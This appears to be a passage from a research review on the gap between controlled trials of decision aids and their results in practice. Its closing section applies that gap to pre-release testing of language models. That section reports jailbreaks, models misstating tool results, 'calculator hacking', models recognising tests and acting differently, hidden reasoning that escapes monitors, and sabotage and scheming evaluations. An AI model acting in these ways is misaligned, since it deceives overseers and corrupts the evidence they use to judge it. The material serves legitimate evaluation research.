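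Endoscopists in the trials may have had a reason to make an extra effort, since Watkins and colleagues point out that they often co-wrote the resulting papers. At Stanford, 48% of the respondents said the software made them expose the bowel wall more thoroughly. Others thought it might have made their colleagues relax, a view most common among the endoscopists with the highest detection rates. In the German trial by Lux and colleagues, endoscopists took about as long to withdraw the camera with the software as without it (a median of 7.5 versus 7.6 minutes) and found about as many adenomas. This fits the idea that extra effort produces much of the gain elsewhere, but one small trial is weak evidence.

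In *A25 Measuring the Observer (Hawthorne) Effect on Adenoma Detection Rates*, Taghiakbari, Coman and colleagues (2023) compared routine colonoscopies with others that an independent observer watched and recorded on video. The observer effect is only a conjectured explanation for the gap between trials and practice until a study like this one includes examinations with and without the software in both conditions.

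#### Different patients and users

IBM publicised figures showing that its cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, agreed with a panel of specialists in up to 96% of lung cancer cases. A later Korean study found 48.9% agreement for colon cancer. Because the two results concern different cancers, the second doesn't show a failure to reproduce the first, although *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) presents it that way. Agreement with specialists also doesn't show that a treatment works. In the Korean study, agreement fell to about 20% among patients aged 70 or over, which is better evidence that agreement depends on the patients.

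If a gap arises because the two studies involve different patients or users, it should shrink when researchers compare similar patients or users in both. In the trial by Lux and colleagues, endoscopists with low detection rates seemed to gain most from the software, but the difference was not significant. In the much larger Veterans roll-out, endoscopists at every level had similar gains. There is therefore little evidence for the popular idea that trials and practice disagree because the software mainly helps weaker endoscopists.

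#### Advice without help

Even correct advice that people believe may leave them with nothing useful to do. Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026), in *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*, give the example of software predicting that an intensive-care patient will need a breathing tube within 48 hours. The patient looks well, nurses already check vital signs every hour, and there is no medical reason yet to give more breathing support, so even a nearly perfect prediction would not change the patient's care. They suggest that developers ask, before building a model, whether staff could take timely action that they would not have taken anyway.

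The third link may also fail after people act. Doctors in Nanjing changed their treatment substantially when they received kidney alerts, but their patients did no better. For the dropout warnings, lack of help is a sensible explanation, but Wisconsin did not systematically record what help flagged pupils received. Such records would be a start, but a stronger test would randomly assign extra counselling to some flagged pupils and some unflagged ones with similar scores. If the counselling helps but the flag alone does not, then the warnings failed because pupils lacked help.

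### Change with repeated use

People may respond to an aid differently on the first day than after a thousand cases. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects to describe such changes. The immediate effect is what happens when someone who has never had the aid receives it. The habituation effect is the difference between a long-standing user and a first-time user on the same date. Adding the two gives the global effect, which is the difference between people who have always had the aid and people who have never had it. The skilling effect is the difference between former users who have just lost the aid and people who never had it.

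Suppose clinicians who have never had an aid decide correctly in 70% of cases. On the same date, first-time users decide correctly in 76%, long-term users in 73%, and users who have just lost the aid in 66%. The immediate effect is +6 points, the habituation effect −3, the global effect +3 and the skilling effect −4. An experiment in which each person used the aid once would measure a six-point benefit, twice a hospital's long-run benefit, and would miss the loss of skill.

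If an aid does harm at first but helps later, staff probably need practice before they use it on real cases. If the benefit fades, they may need retraining, or the software could offer advice only where it is most likely to help. Penda's clinicians heeded more warnings after the first month, but by then they also had coaching and faster software.

Few experiments last long enough to detect any of this. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 206 used laboratory tasks or invented cases. In half of those with usable figures, each participant made 28 decisions or fewer.

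Trials that randomise case by case can also misjudge the benefit of full use, because each person has advice in some cases and not in others. A simplified version of Wang and Baiocchi's model shows the size of the error. Suppose the advice on a yes-or-no decision is right 80% of the time, so each switch from disagreeing to agreeing raises the chance of a correct decision from 20% to 80%. New users switch in 20% of cases, which improves accuracy by 12 points. People who see the advice in every case come to trust it and switch in 40%, a gain of 24 points. If trust grows in proportion to exposure, people who see the advice in half their cases will switch in 30% of those, and the trial will show a gain of 18 points, a quarter less than the benefit of full use. If people instead grow tired of the advice, and the switching rate falls from 40% to 20% with full exposure, the trial will still show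 18 points, but the gain from full use will be only 12.

The design of the Dane County bail trial may have changed how the judge used the risk score. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, the trial's early data came from a single judge, who saw the score only in even-numbered cases. People like to handle similar cases in the same way, so a judge who sees a score half the time may ignore it. A judge might also stop responding if the score flags too many defendants as high risk, or after seeing it make mistakes. The paper models these reactions but does not show that they occurred in the trial. Kosuke Imai's team had looked for effects that carried over from one case to the next and found none, although the test may have been too weak to detect them. Randomly assigning judges to see the score in a quarter, half or all of their cases would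 give a clearer answer.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a more elaborate design, the stepped double wedge. Some people always have the aid, some never do, some start on random dates and some stop on random dates. On any given date, researchers can compare new users with non-users, long-standing users with new ones, and people who have just stopped with people who never started. Because each comparison is between groups on the same date, researchers can't mistake a general trend for habituation. The Polish colonoscopy study, which found lower detection after endoscopists had used the software, lacked this protection.

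The design splits participants into many small groups, so it needs many participants to produce accurate estimates. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, where exposure raised agreement with the advice by up to 20 points, the new design estimated the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation once it had about 175 decision-makers. Where exposure raised agreement by at most five points, it needed nearly 3,700. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers.

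### Causes that distort the comparison

Two studies can appear to disagree because they measured different outcomes. HCPLive's *Research on AI Use in Colonoscopies Produces Mixed Results* describes one Spanish trial of polyp-detection software with 3,213 patients. Endoscopists found an average of 1.12 tiny adenomas per patient with the software and 0.97 without it, a significant gain, but they found advanced growths in nearly the same share of patients, 34.8% with it and 34.6% without. If two teams had each published one of these results, readers would probably have looked for differences between the hospitals to explain the disagreement.

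The same contrast appears across medicine. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* covers 66 trials of ways to make computerised advice more effective. The improved versions led clinicians to follow recommended practice more often but made little or no difference to patients' outcomes. The reviewers suggest the trials may have been unable to detect small improvements in health. Measuring both outcomes in the same people, in a study large enough to detect changes in the rarer one, would show whether following recommended practice is a good stand-in for patients' health.

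The effect of developers' involvement is harder to judge. The aid's developers co-wrote 48 of the 55 studies that Kouri and colleagues pooled. Developers may choose comparisons that flatter the aid. Epic's choice of label for its sepsis score had that effect, whether or not anyone intended it. Developers may also install the aid unusually well and train staff carefully, in which case the larger benefit is real but hard to repeat. An independent trial of the same product with the same training would separate these possibilities. Without one, developer bias is mostly conjecture.

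Journals and researchers may also leave unfavourable trials unpublished. Suppose an aid improves an outcome by four points and many small trials test it, each with a standard error of four points. A trial needs a gain of about eight points to reach significance. If only significant gains are published, every published trial will show at least about twice the true benefit, even if nobody falsifies data. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for acute care management* describes such selection as likely in its field, where many trials were small. For the aids in the table, selective publication is still only a suspicion. To confirm it, researchers would have to follow every registered trial and find that the unpublished ones had worse results.

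Data from practice have their own distortions. An untreated comparison group, like the one in the Veterans roll-out, shows how much outcomes would have changed without the aid. The kidney-alert studies in Pittsburgh, Birmingham and Brazil had no such group.

Hospitals and courts that adopt an aid first may be better run or more enthusiastic than the rest. Researchers can check records from before adoption for an existing advantage, or avoid the problem by randomising the order of the roll-out. These cases offer little direct evidence of an early-adopter effect, though it is reasonable to suspect one in general. Virginia's pilot courts, for example, got about the same results from the risk score as the rest of the state.

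Changes in record-keeping are easier to detect. If recorded cases jump when an alert is introduced, but the number that meet a fixed blood-test rule stays level, doctors are recording a larger share of the same cases. How much this contributed to the falls in deaths after kidney alerts is still conjecture. At Penda, reviewers who watched or recorded the consultations could check whether care had improved as much as the notes.

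Finally, small samples can produce a disagreement by chance alone. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* reports that the detection rates of the three endoscopists at a rural American centre rose by about 2, 7 and 9 points with the software. Only the largest rise was significant, but that is not a reason to look for something special about that endoscopist.

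People can over-interpret an unfavourable trial in the same way. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* found that detection was almost the same with and without the software. But with 497 patients, the interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +9 points. The result is therefore compatible with both no gain and the eight-point gain in the pooled trials. The trial would have needed about 1,500 patients in each group, six times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain.

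## How often trials and deployment data disagree

The seven cases show why controlled tests and practice can disagree, but not how often they do. Most of the cases became known because a later result contradicted an earlier one. Suppose 1,000 decision aids have been studied both in controlled tests and in practice, and the results conflict for 100 of them, or 10%. If researchers and journalists cover half of those 100 but only 1% of the other 900, readers will hear of 50 aids with conflicting results and nine without, and the rate of conflict will seem to be about 85%.

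Published evidence can also understate how often trials and deployment data disagree. A hospital that switches off a disappointing alert has little reason to publish its figures, so the alert's favourable trial may go unchallenged.

A proper count would start from a list, such as every aid a regulator cleared in a given year, drawn up before anyone knew how the aids would perform. For each aid, researchers would need a controlled evaluation and deployment data on the same outcome. They would also need to decide in advance what counts as disagreement. The evidence is the hardest part to get, since only 12 of the 505 AI devices with clinical studies in the FDA review described earlier had a randomised one. Excluding aids that lack either kind of evidence would bring back the selection problem, because researchers may be more likely to study an aid in practice if it is popular or if they already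 doubt it.

None of the reviews discussed here counts how often trials and deployment data disagree for decision aids. The closest substitutes are counts for drugs and other treatments, and reviews of trials of computerised advice.

### Counts from drugs and diets

The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues covers 106 pairs of studies, each a randomised trial and an attempt to copy it using existing data, mostly patient records. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.58, where 1 means that one set predicts the other perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. In 84 pairs (79%), chance could explain the difference between the results, according to the z test used in the first section. If both studies in every pair had measured the same effect without bias, about 95% of pairs would have passed this test.

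Agreement was better in the 62 pairs where the records-based study matched the trial's design more closely. In these pairs, the records captured the comparison treatment and the outcome reasonably well, and the trial had no feature that records can't reproduce, such as a treatment that starts in hospital. The correlation was 0.83, and 87% of the pairs agreed, compared with 68% (30) of the other 44. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from pairs in which the two studies addressed slightly different questions.

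These figures may be too favourable, because all the researchers copying a trial could look up its result beforehand. Only 17 of the 49 publications had a public protocol. Some teams may have chosen the analysis that came closest to the trial's result, or left copies that didn't match it unpublished.

Salcher-Konrad and colleagues provide a partial check on this, since non-randomised studies came before the first trial for 146 of their 346 drug questions. The two kinds of evidence differed beyond chance for 31 of those 146 questions (21%) and for 23 of the other 200 (11.5%). Chance doesn't readily explain a gap that large (z = 2.4). Knowing the trial's result may have helped later researchers match it, but doctors may also run trials mainly on questions where they distrust the earlier studies.

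In *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, Hong, Jansen and colleagues (2021) compared 74 pairs of pooled results from 29 drug reviews, with one result in each pair from trials and the other from observational studies. The two results pointed in opposite directions in 30 pairs, but the difference was statistically significant in only 15 pairs, 13 of which also pointed in opposite directions. If a drug has no effect, each result will fall slightly above or below a ratio of 1 by chance, so about half of such pairs will point in opposite directions even when every study is sound.

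Eight of the 74 pairs compare the same trial result, on heart-failure admissions among people taking a class of diabetes drugs, with different observational estimates, so the pairs are not all independent tests. By the z test, four of those eight are among the 13 serious conflicts. This overlap has little effect on the overall rate. When Hong and colleagues kept only one pair per review, six of 29 pairs still had opposite and significantly different results.

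Diet is a little closer to decision aids, because its effects depend partly on what people choose to do. Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*, matched single trials with single cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time without assigning them a diet. For yes-or-no outcomes such as developing cancer, the two studies found effects in the same direction in 32 of 54 pairs, and their results differed significantly in nine. However, most of the pairs concerned vitamins and other nutrients, and taking a vitamin tablet is more like taking a drug than responding to an alert.

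### How the rule changes the rate

The next table gives the share of pairs that disagree under each rule. A dash means that the review did not report the figure.

| Rule for disagreement | Wang (106 drug and other pairs) | Hong (74 drug pairs) | Salcher-Konrad (346 drug questions) | Stadelmaier (54 nutrition pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference is beyond chance | 21% | 20% | 16% | 17% |
| Different conclusions about significance | 50% | – | 38% | – |
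| Not in the same direction | – | 41% | – | 41% |
| Large difference in size | 17% | 43% | 35% | – |
| Opposite directions and a difference beyond chance | – | 18% | – | – |
| One shows significant benefit, the other significant harm | – | – | 1% | – |

Wang and Hong call a difference large when one ratio is more than about 1.4 times the other, while Salcher-Konrad does so when one odds ratio is at least twice the other.

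Depending on the rule for defining disagreement, a writer could report that the two kinds of evidence conflict half the time or one time in a hundred. The first row varies much less than the others. All four reviews found rates of disagreement beyond chance between 16% and 21%, although they covered different treatments and matched their studies in different ways. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so the excess is 11 to 16 percentage points.

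Comparing studies by whether their results are significant makes disagreement look much more common than it is. Suppose a drug works, and a trial and a cohort study each have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Only one of them will find a significant effect in 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though both measure the same effect correctly. Most of Salcher-Konrad's 38% could arise this way. The early trial and practice estimates for polyp-detection software also differed in significance, but chance could explain the difference between them.

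The size of the difference is also a poor guide when studies are small. The typical trial in Salcher-Konrad's sample had about 100 participants, and at that size chance can easily make one odds ratio twice another. Small studies have the opposite effect on the first row, where they can hide a real conflict. The two kinds of evidence could therefore differ by an amount that matters on well over 16% of drug questions. The share could also be higher because Salcher-Konrad and colleagues included only questions for which an earlier reviewer had combined both kinds of evidence in one average, and reviewers who saw a glaring conflict may have kept them apart.

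Trials and cohort studies can agree on average yet differ widely on a single question, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Bröckelmann, Balduzzi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating agreement between bodies of evidence*, compared the two on 129 medical questions and found an average ratio of 1.04 (interval 0.97 to 1.11) between their results for yes-or-no outcomes. In the nutrition study, the average was 1.00, but Stadelmaier and colleagues estimated that the ratio for a new pair of nutrition studies would probably fall between 0.64 and 1.56. If the trial's risk ratio were 0.80, the cohort study's could be anywhere from 0.51, a very large benefit, to 1.25, a harm.

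Bröckelmann and colleagues found that results varied most where the patients, treatments or outcomes were least alike. Only two of their 129 pairs addressed nearly identical questions.

### Why the rate for decision aids may be higher

Of Wang's 106 pairs, 99 (93%) concerned drugs, 5 surgery and 2 medical devices. The review excluded behavioural, educational and policy interventions because they are complex, depend on context and are hard to standardise or measure in ordinary practice.

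Those are good reasons to leave them out of a study of statistical methods, but they describe decision aids well. An alert's effect depends on what staff do with it, which varies from ward to ward, whereas a tablet has the same ingredients in every hospital, even if some patients forget to take it. The true effect of a decision aid should therefore differ more between trial and practice than that of a drug.

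Every comparison in these counts also includes a randomised trial. For many decision aids, the only controlled evaluation is an accuracy test, which doesn't measure benefit. The figure of 16% to 21% is best treated as a rough lower guess for aids that have a randomised trial, and it doesn't apply to the rest.

### Trials of computerised advice

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials, most of them randomised, to estimate how much a typical aid improves care. The trials covered 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. All the aids gave clinicians on-screen advice, such as a prompt to vaccinate a patient or change a prescription, inside their usual records software. The review left out aids for reading medical images.

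On average, the advice raised the share of patients who got the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the median control group, 39.4% of patients got it, so an aid would raise the figure to about 45%. Thirty trials also reported yes-or-no measures of health, such as whether patients reached their blood-pressure target. The median improvement on these measures was 0.3 points, and in a quarter of the trials the result was at least 0.7 points worse with the aid.

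A quarter of the trials reported gains in recommended care of 10 percentage points or more, and one reported 62. Chance explains only about a quarter of the variation between trials. The rest reflects real differences, but Kwan and colleagues could not identify their causes. Effects were larger in children's care and where few patients had been getting the recommended care, but these two factors explained almost none of the variation. Kwan (2020) commented on the review in *What I have learned about clinical decision support systems*, calling putting such systems into use largely "a game of trial and error".

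Suppose a hospital reads that a typical trial found an impressive gain of 20 points. Since about a quarter of the variation is chance, a reasonable estimate of the true effect in that trial is roughly a quarter of the way back towards the average, or 17 points. Nobody knows whether such gains more often come from an unusually good aid or from a trial hospital that was unusually good at using it. In the first case, the hospital reading about the trial can hope for a similar gain, but in the second it should expect something nearer to 6 points.

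Reported gains were also 3.7 points larger in small trials than in large ones (interval 0.2 to 7.3). Researchers may have supported the staff more closely in small trials, or small trials with poor results may have gone unpublished.

An older review suggests that a trial's results depend heavily on who runs it. Garg, Adhikari and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance*, examined 100 controlled trials and counted an aid as successful if at least half of the measured outcomes improved significantly. By that standard, aids improved clinicians' performance in 62 of 97 trials, but patients' outcomes in only seven of 52. Aids improved clinicians' performance in 74% of the trials run by people who had also developed the software, compared with 28% of the other trials.

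Garg and colleagues thought that developers' enthusiasm and technical support might have produced a real benefit, but that biased assessment or selective publication might also have exaggerated it. A hospital that buys the same product would not get the extra benefit in either case, so 28% is probably the more relevant figure.

A later review from the same research group, *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013), found a similar pattern. Across 162 randomised trials, the odds of success were 4.35 times as high when developers evaluated their own system (interval 1.66 to 11.44). Garg's percentages correspond to an odds ratio of about 7, so the gap looks smaller in this larger set of trials, but the interval includes 7. The two reviews are also not fully independent, because they cover many of the same years of research.

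Roshanov and colleagues also found that aids did worse when their advice appeared inside electronic records or ordering software (odds ratio 0.37, interval 0.17 to 0.80). They suspected that one more prompt among many is easy to ignore. Since hospitals now deliver most alerts through their records software, current aids may do worse than stand-alone programs did in older trials.

None of these reviews can show how often trials and deployment data disagree. Kwan and colleagues included only controlled trials, and Garg and colleagues excluded before-and-after studies.

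### Nudges in journals and in government

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared early research with large-scale use more directly, though they studied nudges instead of decision aids. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a simpler form or a reminder letter, that leaves people free to choose and doesn't change what they stand to gain. Like a decision aid, it works only if people respond to it.

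In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with 126 randomised trials from two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural research in government. The government trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points, about a sixth as much, in the government trials. This is shrinkage in the sense used earlier, since the nudges still worked on average.

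DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, rather than to the conditions of large-scale use. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges themselves. The government units had kept a record of every trial they ran, so selective publication could not inflate their average.

In an earlier draft, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) reported that the median nudge in the journals had 484 people in its treatment group, compared with 10,006 in the government trials. At the usual academic sample size, a nudge needed an effect of about 4.4 points to be statistically significant, three times the government average. They estimated that researchers were only about a tenth as likely to write up and publish a trial without significant results as one with them. A nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points would therefore mostly be published when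 chance had greatly inflated its measured effect.

The draft also tested whether having academics on the team made nudges more effective, much as developers seem to make decision aids more successful, and found no sign of it. Government trials with direct academic involvement had an average effect of 1.0 points, compared with 1.7 for the unit that worked without academics.

People who knew the published research overestimated the effect of nudges in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and practitioners to predict the average effect, and the median guess was 4 percentage points. The median guess among people who ran nudges for a living was closer, at 1.95 points.

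Both sets of results come from randomised trials, so they don't compare trials with deployment data. Most of the government nudges were also letters and emails to the public, not advice to professionals. The results are still relevant to decision aids because they show that an average of published trials can be several times too high even if every trial was sound. Nobody has yet assembled a complete record of unpublished decision-aid trials, which would show whether the published average for these aids is too high by a similar amount.

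### What a passed test is worth

Without a base rate from real data, an invented example can still show how much a good trial result should raise a buyer's confidence. Suppose that 40% of new decision aids would be useful in the buyer's hospital, and that a randomised trial gives a favourable result for 80% of useful aids and 20% of useless ones. Chance alone would make only about 2.5% of useless aids look significantly beneficial, so the 20% leaves ample room for bias, selective reporting and benefits that exist only in the trial.

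If 32 of 40 useful aids and 12 of 60 useless ones pass their trials, the buyer sees 44 favourable trials. The buyer can then be 73% confident (32/44) that an aid that passed is useful. The other 12 aids that passed, more than a quarter, would disappoint in use.

Now assume that an accuracy test on past records passes 90% of useful aids and 60% of useless ones. Useless aids pass so often because an aid can rank patients well and still change nothing. Of the same 100 aids, 36 useful and 36 useless ones pass, so a pass raises the buyer's confidence that an aid is useful only from 40% to 50%.

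With these numbers, failing the accuracy test is as strong evidence against an aid as failing the trial. Eight useful and 48 useless aids fail the trial, and four useful and 24 useless ones fail the accuracy test, so in both cases one failed aid in seven is useful. A hospital could sensibly use the cheap accuracy test to reject aids while still refusing to buy one just because it passed.

The starting share matters as much as the quality of the test.

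| Share of aids that are useful (assumed) | Confidence after passing the trial | Confidence after passing the accuracy test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 14% |
| 40% | 73% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% | 78% |

Which row applies depends partly on what "useful" means. If an aid only has to change what clinicians do, the middle or bottom row is plausible, given Garg's and Kwan's reviews. If it has to improve patients' health, the top row may be nearer the truth. Only seven of Garg's 52 trials found such an improvement, though many of the 52 were too small to detect one.

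The same arithmetic applies when an aid passes its trial but appears to fail in deployment. Suppose the hospital runs a before-and-after study that finds a benefit for 80% of useful aids and, because other things are improving too, for 30% of useless ones. Of the 32 useful aids that passed the trial, about six will now appear to fail, as will about eight of the 12 useless ones. An aid with this mixed record has a 43% chance of being useful, almost the same as before either study. If the second study were instead a large randomised roll-out that gave the wrong answer for only 5% of aids of either kind, a negative result would lower that chance to 12%. These figures assume that the two studies' errors are independent. If both studies relied on the same flawed outcome, such as a diagnosis that the alert made more common, the second would add less information than calculated here.

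## What this implies for testing AI systems before release

An AI company with a newly trained language model is in much the same position as a hospital deciding whether to buy an alert. It has test results and must judge what they imply for use by people it hasn't yet observed. The tests it runs before release, called pre-deployment evaluations, mostly measure ability, misbehaviour or resistance to misuse. Ability tests cover useful skills, such as programming, and dangerous ones, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Misbehaviour tests count how often the model does things its developer doesn't want, such as lying about its own work. Testers measure resistance to misuse by trying to get harmful help from the model, often with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training.

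Companies and governments base important release decisions partly on these tests, according to Bengio and colleagues. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

A bad test result does not always stop a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company used tests of deception and false statements mainly to track progress. OpenAI describes a later model, GPT-6 Astra, as having to pass a test of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) before staff could use it internally. Testing that early makes sense for a model that can operate computers, because it could do damage before any customer has access. OpenAI had already paused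 some of Astra's training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues concluded in early 2026 that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. They call this the "evaluation gap". One reason for it is that many tests don't measure the ability they are meant to. For example, a model can often answer a multiple-choice question by using a shortcut, which inflates its score.

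Test scores can also miss behaviour that matters to users. In one experiment, researchers trained models to sound warm or empathetic, which raised their rates of errors, such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, by 10 to 30 percentage points. Their benchmark scores were still similar to those of the more reliable models. Testers also can't think of everything users will try. For example, researchers have got around safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

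These examples show that tests can miss serious problems, but not how often they do. Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study of more than 300,000 "real interactions", but this is probably the Hippocratic AI evaluation described earlier, which was based on test calls. To measure the gap between test results and performance in use, someone has to write down what a test predicts and then compare that with what happens.

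### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

OpenAI researchers made such a comparison for ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which works like this:

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
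2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Software searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and the researchers add any important ones to their list.
4. A language model acting as a grader checks the replies for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. If it flags 20 replies in 100,000, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

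The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team worked out in retrospect what the method would have predicted. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts before seeing the outcomes. It registered a first set before the model's release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered the final set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team saw the data from use.

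The main alternative to the simulation was an older test made up of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI uses this test for launch decisions, according to its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The test covers only banned content, such as hate or help with violence. Among comparable cases in which the real rate of misbehavior changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 (92%) and the older test in 7 of 13 (54%).

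This comparison makes the simulation look somewhat better than it was. Three of the older test's six errors concerned extremist content, where it found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the older test seven. A company also can't know before release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the older test 16 times. For GPT-5.4, the only model with blinded forecasts, each method was right for seven of the nine kinds of banned content.

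Across 60 forecasts for three models, forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. But much of that correlation arises because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change since GPT-5.2. Both had a median error of a factor of about 1.5. On the scoring rule the team chose in advance, the simulation did better than "no change" for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but did not beat it overall (p = 0.66).

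The simulation was more useful where rates had changed. For 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, it forecast the rate better than assuming no change. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts.

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
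| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting information as true against its own reasoning | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it tripled, and the forecast was 21 times too low. A developer who trusted the forecast might have stopped working on the problem.

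Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find new problems. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before that model's release. However, this is only one success, identified in retrospect, with a fairly common behaviour. The search found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. If the search detects anything that appears at least ten times, this result suggests that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 replies per 100,000.

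The simulation also predicted GPT-5.4's rates better than the older test for six of nine kinds of banned content (p = 0.047). The team warns against treating this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the older test's figures after seeing the outcomes. The correction made their method look less impressive. With the forecasts registered before release, the same comparison had a p-value of 0.13.

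### Where the forecasts went wrong

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real service or because users ask for different things after the release. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by rerunning the simulation with conversations from the period when GPT-5.4 was in use. The requests then matched, so any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the environment or from chance. They measured the effect of changed requests by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies to the old conversations with its simulated replies to the new ones.

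The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The team suspects the main cause was the software that produced the simulated replies, which differed from the software for real users. They have since fixed it. In terms of the formula from the first section, the largest errors came mostly from bias in the test, not from a true difference between test and use.

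That is encouraging, because a company can fix its test environment but can't control what users ask. However, GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 by only a few months, and people probably used the two models in similar ways. When a model has new abilities, people may ask it for things that don't appear in any old conversation.

Simulating a coding agent is harder than simulating a chat because the agent may use hundreds of tools, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original session and a copy of the code. They then asked a third model to tell a real session from a simulated one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had no access to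 the original session or code. This shows that the simulated sessions look realistic to a language model, but not that the forecasts are accurate.

OpenAI has since used the method on a newer model. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the simulated rates with those in later use would show whether the simulation was accurate.

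Even an accurate forecast covers only part of what can go wrong. The main study left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. It also used replies flagged by a grader as a substitute for actual harm to people. Because the same grader checked both simulated and real replies, any misbehaviour it missed would be missing from both counts. Some kinds of deception are visible only in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra can hide its reasoning from internal monitors, which would make such deception harder to count both before and after release.

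### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It loosely resembles the observer effect in the colonoscopy trials, except that the endoscopists knew they were in a study, while a model has to infer from clues that it is being tested. Being observed probably makes an endoscopist take some extra care with the same task, but a model could in principle behave well only when it detects a test.

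Most tests are easy for a model to detect. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether sessions were tests or real use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests "evaluations", mainly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to only 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. Deployment simulation therefore largely avoids detection, at least for chats.

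A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that knowledge. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes stronger evidence that models do, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. A model took more covert actions when researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning. Models can also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic researchers found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in a popular programming test but in fewer than 1% of real conversations.

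How much this matters depends on the claim being made. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example in which a model schemes against its developers in 5% of test cases and the limit for safe use is 10%. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 25%, and the model fails the standard it appeared to meet. More tests of the same kind would only make the 5% estimate more precise. A claim that a model can do something dangerous is much more reliable, because the model has already done it once.

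The UK government's AI Security Institute has tried to make its tests harder to recognise as tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Another language model simulated the human user and the computer tools.

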